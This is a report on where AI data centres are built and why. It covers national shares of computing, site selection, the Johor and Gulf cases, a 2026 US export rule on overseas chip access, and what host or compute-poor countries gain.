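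Hosting data centres is mainly a question for growing industrial economies. Countries where many households still lack electricity have few large data centres and mostly rent computing from abroad.

### Where the computing is now

The United States has about half of the world's data-centre capacity of all kinds and about half of announced additions, according to the IEA. Its share of AI computing is larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, put it at about three-quarters in May 2025, with China second at 15%. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports a Chinese academician's figures of 46% for the United States and 21% for China. These figures appear to cover all kinds of computing, which may explain much of the difference.

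More recent estimates suggest that China's share of AI computing is nearer 12%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing. That implies a total of about 2 million for China, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million. The 12% figure is rough because the number of smuggled chips could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

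China's AI computing capacity grew by 146% in the year to September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). Stanford HAI's figures show the world total growing by about 230% a year, so China's share of the total may be shrinking. DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) forecasts that the United States will keep a substantial lead in data-centre capacity through 2030. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that only three of the roughly 60 largest AI sites open or under construction are in China.

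Most other countries have very little data-centre capacity. The IEA found that 60% of the world's people live in countries with 9% of the total, so the other 40% have about 15 times as much capacity per person. Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing by the end of 2025, including their chips abroad.

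New data centres are mostly joining existing clusters, which the IEA defines as groups of sites with at least 500 MW of capacity within about 100 km. These clusters contain about 65% of the capacity under construction and nearly 55% of what developers have announced but not started. Much of the rest would form new clusters, including the first ones in developing economies. Only in the Middle East and Africa are sites more scattered. Very large AI data centres also tend to be near cities; in the United States, 19 of the 21 that the IEA examined were within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

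### How companies choose a site

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100 MW AI data centre in each of ten countries. The table shows how much value the US data centre would lose over its life if conditions changed.

| Change | Loss ($ million) |
| --- | --- |
| Opening a year late | 543 |
| Electricity at twice the price | 441 |
| No state tax breaks | 338 |
| A 20% tariff on servers, partly passed on to buyers | 172 |
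| A hot climate instead of a cool one | 60 |

In the model, electricity costs less than 5% of the data centre's revenue. Computers make up 70 to 80% of the construction cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so a developer saves little by building in a country with low wages and cheap land.

Speed differs much more between countries. A typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. These estimates date from before the 2026 war in the Middle East. In Abilene, Texas, OpenAI got the first 147 MW of a campus running in 13 months. The American company Colt opened a 100 MW site in Mumbai six years after buying the land. India ranks fifth of the ten countries in the model, but would rise to second if it built a year faster.

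India is the only poorer country in the comparison. The model also assumes that the company uses its own cash, so it leaves out the higher borrowing costs in riskier countries. A country with frequent power cuts would probably rank well below India, because the developer would need more backup power and would want a higher return.

Besides power, a site needs fibre-optic links, engineers, a legal right to import chips and reasonably predictable laws. Some laws require local computing regardless of the power supply. India's central bank, for example, makes payment companies store Indian payment data in the country.

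*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used language models to sort company reports, policy documents and news about six large American firms. It found that closeness to users now matters less than ample renewable power, strong grids, cool weather and stable policy. North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific region account for over 90% of the AI capacity it projects. The study estimates likely sites rather than counting finished ones, and it leaves out Chinese companies and state-backed Gulf firms.

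### Why AI can run far from its users

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. A message from Nairobi to Virginia and back covers at least 24,000 km, which takes 0.12 seconds, or somewhat longer because cables don't run straight. This delay is a nuisance for a video game or a database that has to exchange many messages one after another, but a chatbot's user would hardly notice it because the answer takes several seconds to write.

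The thousands of chips that train a model need to be close together because they exchange data for weeks, but they can be far from any city because no users are waiting for a response. A company could therefore train models wherever it finds spare power. Running finished models now takes more electricity than training them, according to the IEA, but much of that work can also happen far from users. The exceptions include live voice conversations and work with data that must legally stay in its home country.

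Computing is also much easier to export than electricity. A thousand-word answer takes up a few kilobytes, and sending it through an undersea cable costs almost nothing. A country with a remote dam or geothermal field could in principle sell its power abroad as computing, without building a transmission line to its neighbours. That was part of the appeal of Kenya's stalled campus. In practice, data centres have stayed clustered, which suggests that companies seldom go far for power when they can still get it near an existing site.

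### How Johor became a hub

When a cluster of data centres runs short of room, growth can move nearby, as it did from Singapore to Johor, in southern Malaysia. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to early 2022 because they used so much of its power and land. Johor had both and is just across a narrow strait, so data centres there could serve Singapore with almost no network delay.

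Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment the country approved, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

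In November 2026 Malaysia's investment minister put the combined maximum demand of the country's 117 data centres at 23.5 GW. That is more than Peninsular Malaysia's peak demand and nearly four times the roughly 6 GW that the IEA counts as proposed across Southeast Asia. The minister's figure is probably what the sites could draw if their owners completed every planned phase, so it is a poor measure of how much power they use now.

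### The Gulf before and after the war

Developers have proposed almost 10 GW of data centres in the Gulf, where the main host countries have gas, sunshine, state money and governments that can approve projects quickly. These countries are rich, but they buy turbines from the same makers as poorer ones. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced plans for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, including a 1 GW site for OpenAI called Stargate UAE. Abu Dhabi's state renewables company is building 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries, which together should supply 1 GW day and night.

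The 2026 war made the Gulf a riskier place to build. An Iranian drone struck an Amazon data centre, and Iran's military publicly threatened Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. Disruption at the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah also made it harder to bring in building materials.

| Scenario | Assumed effects | Value of a UAE site compared with an American one |
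| --- | --- | --- |
| No war | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | Six-month delay, building costs up 10%, insurance at 0.5% of the investment a year | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | One-year delay, building costs up 20%, insurance at 1% a year | 7.8% lower |

In the long-war scenario, the UAE falls from first to sixth of the ten countries. That scenario now looks closer to events because the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed through the third quarter, and it may even be too mild. If insurance rates were 5% a year, covering a 100 MW data centre worth $4 to $5 billion would cost $200 to $250 million annually, compared with about $56 million for its electricity at 7.5 cents per kWh. However, owners could insure only part of the investment, and insurance rates may have fallen since the spring.

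Others were more optimistic, at least early in the war. Alexander (2026) finished a first version of *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* in late February, just before the fighting, and still took a favourable view in April. That month, Epoch AI judged that a long Hormuz crisis probably wouldn't derail the worldwide expansion of AI computing, but could slow it and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

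The IEA now considers that physical security may influence where companies build data centres, since the largest sites under construction cost $20 to $50 billion each. Security concerns could send some projects to India or Southeast Asia, or could equally keep more of them in the United States.

### The American rule on overseas data centres

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies responded partly by renting computing power in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. A new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026), the American export-control agency, said the aim was to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions.

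Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main changes, the first of which applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such computing have 90 days to get a licence.

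The rule sets a low threshold of 12 million units of processing performance. An H100 has about 15,800, so roughly 760 of these chips would reach it. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) gives the peak power of a server with eight H100s as 10.2 kW, so 760 chips would draw about 1 MW at peak. A Malaysian campus of several hundred megawatts could therefore need a licence even if Chinese customers used less than 1% of it. The rule can also add together sites that share work over a network.

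The second change requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent can qualify for an exemption, so Microsoft or Google can keep expanding in Johor more easily than a Malaysian company. The rule also restores licence requirements for older groups of countries, which have long included the Gulf states and Pakistan.

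Lenders had begun to pull back before the rule appeared. By November 13, about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stopped, according to bankers cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Eleven days later, the United States blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related firms. One of them, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). Malaysia told operators not to serve the seven firms and is considering a law to monitor data centres and their chips, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (AsiaOne, 2026).

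A former project manager told Mustaffa that up to half of the future data centre capacity that companies have signed for in Southeast Asia may never open. This is one unnamed person's guess, but it matters to utilities because the manager said operators had contracted for large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, keeping half for Chinese customers. They expected profits to exceed any penalty for not using the electricity.

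If data centres never used half of the roughly 6 GW that Malaysia's main utility has agreed to supply them, demand would fall 3 GW short, an amount equal to 15% of the peninsula's peak demand. Other customers would take nearly three years to make up the shortfall if their demand grew by 5% a year. The loss would be smaller if the utility hasn't yet built for that load, or if American companies take over the sites. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but not left.

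Chinese companies will presumably do more of their computing at home. China has plenty of power, but Chinese chips generally use more electricity for the same work. The rule could therefore move demand from Malaysia's grid to China's and increase total electricity use, while leaving more LNG for other Asian buyers.

### Power equipment as a tool of diplomacy

Chips give the United States unusually strong leverage because its companies design most of the leading ones and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of them. Suppliers of power equipment are less concentrated. The leading turbine makers are American, German and Japanese, while China leads in solar panels, batteries and transformers.

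How long a supplier country's leverage lasts also depends on the equipment. A solar panel works for decades without further help from the country that made it. A large turbine needs parts from its maker, so the maker's government can still disrupt its operation by restricting them. AI chips become outdated within a few years, and a host country needs new permission each time it replaces them.

Governments have long used their influence to sell power equipment. In 2015, during the Egyptian president's visit to Berlin, Siemens signed an €8 billion deal with Egypt, mainly for three giant gas plants. German export guarantees supported the loans for it. In 2018 American officials pressed Iraq to give General Electric a share of contracts that had seemed likely to go to Siemens, and Iraq signed preliminary agreements with both companies. Chinese state banks have financed many of the power stations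 that Chinese companies built in Pakistan.

Governments have also withheld equipment. After Russia annexed Crimea, European sanctions barred companies from supplying turbines there. Siemens turbines still reached Crimea in 2017, which caused a diplomatic dispute.

The 2025 agreement between the United States and the UAE is the clearest example of a deal linking power, money and AI. The UAE gained a way to get advanced chips, and it promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those it builds at home. Few poorer countries could make a similar offer.

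Governments might offer places in the turbine queue in return for political favours, but this is still conjecture. The American government might try, since it can already order manufacturers to put defence work first. Vietnam's orders from GE Vernova may help it in trade talks with the United States, which complains about its large trade deficit with Vietnam. But a utility that needs efficient turbines has reasons to buy them from GE Vernova regardless of politics.

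### What does a poorer host gain?

Supporters of hosting data centres expect investment, tax revenue, skilled jobs and some influence over AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries where companies build will shape who controls AI and how people use it. Critics reply that the host country provides power, land and water while foreign companies keep most of the income.

In the model, a 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, or up to $2.4 billion a year. At Malaysia's price of about 14 cents per kWh, its electricity bill would be around $104 million a year, a little over 4% of its income. Most of the rest pays for chips made elsewhere or goes to the owner. The utility's share can still help pay for a power station, but the country earns much more if it also taxes the profits.

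Many governments give up some of that tax to attract projects. In 2026, India offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to the world from Indian data centres. In the model, American state tax breaks are worth $338 million to a 100 MW site, while a six-month delay costs it $353 million, so a government that could supply power six months sooner might attract the same company without a tax break. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise against subsidising such a profitable industry, and suggest offering faster approval in return for tax commitments or investment in the grid.

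Data centres create few permanent jobs for their cost. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that a typical large building needed about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction but only around 50 once it opened. Staffing may be higher where wages are low. Some local firms also gain work in cooling, security and electrical maintenance.

Cooling data centres can seriously strain water supplies in dry places. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* estimates that evaporative cooling in hot climates uses 1.8 to 3 litres of water for each kWh the computers consume. At that rate, a site whose computers draw 85 MW on average needs 1.3 to 2.2 billion litres a year, enough for roughly 70,000 to 120,000 people at 50 litres each a day.

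Places that host data centres can sometimes get better terms. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes how in 2024 a Chilean court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre, ruling that the assessment had to consider climate change's effect on Santiago's groundwater. Google withdrew the design and said its next proposal would use air cooling, which saves water but usually needs more electricity from the grid.

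Having chips in a country doesn't guarantee that local people can use them. The chips that Speedmatrix reportedly ran in Johor served a Chinese company. India has a separate government programme for access, which by late 2025 had arranged for researchers and start-ups to rent some 38,000 AI chips for about 65 rupees (under a dollar) an hour each.

The claim that countries gain a say in AI by hosting data centres looks weak after November 2026. Malaysia had one of Asia's largest data-centre industries, yet the American government decided which customers it could serve. A host has more influence if it can also offer money, as the UAE did, or a large market, as India can.

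### Countries with little power and few data centres

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions (groups of data centres that rent out computing) in only 39 countries. Only 30 of those countries had regions with AI chips. The researchers call places with none a "Compute Desert".

Such a country loses the taxes and construction work that a data centre would bring, and possibly a large customer for its power. Its people can still use AI, because they can reach models abroad over the internet. A small national research centre would need very little electricity. A cluster of 1,024 H100 chips draws 1.6 to 2.4 MW, depending mostly on how efficient the cooling is. That is at most 0.1% of Kenya's peak demand.

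Money is a bigger obstacle. At the IEA's average cost of about $45,000 per kW, the 1.6 MW version would cost around $70 million. Repaying that over five years at a 12% cost of capital takes $20 million a year, and electricity at 15 cents per kWh adds $2 million. Renting the same number of chips abroad around the clock would cost $27 million a year, assuming a price of $3 an hour each. The country would save money by owning the chips only if it kept them busy more than about 80% of the time. Few universities in poorer countries could keep them that busy alone, though several countries could share a cluster.

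Renting computing from abroad is also risky because the country pays in dollars and its access depends on foreign companies, foreign governments and a few cables. In March 2024, damage to several undersea cables off West Africa disrupted the internet in more than ten countries. A hospital or tax office that relied on an AI model hosted abroad would have struggled. A modest local data centre could keep essential services running with smaller models that anyone can download.

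The location of a data centre hardly matters to households without electricity. To use an AI model, they need a charged phone and an affordable signal, whether the model runs in Virginia, Johor or their own capital. Charging a phone every day takes about 6 kWh a year, which even a small solar kit can supply.
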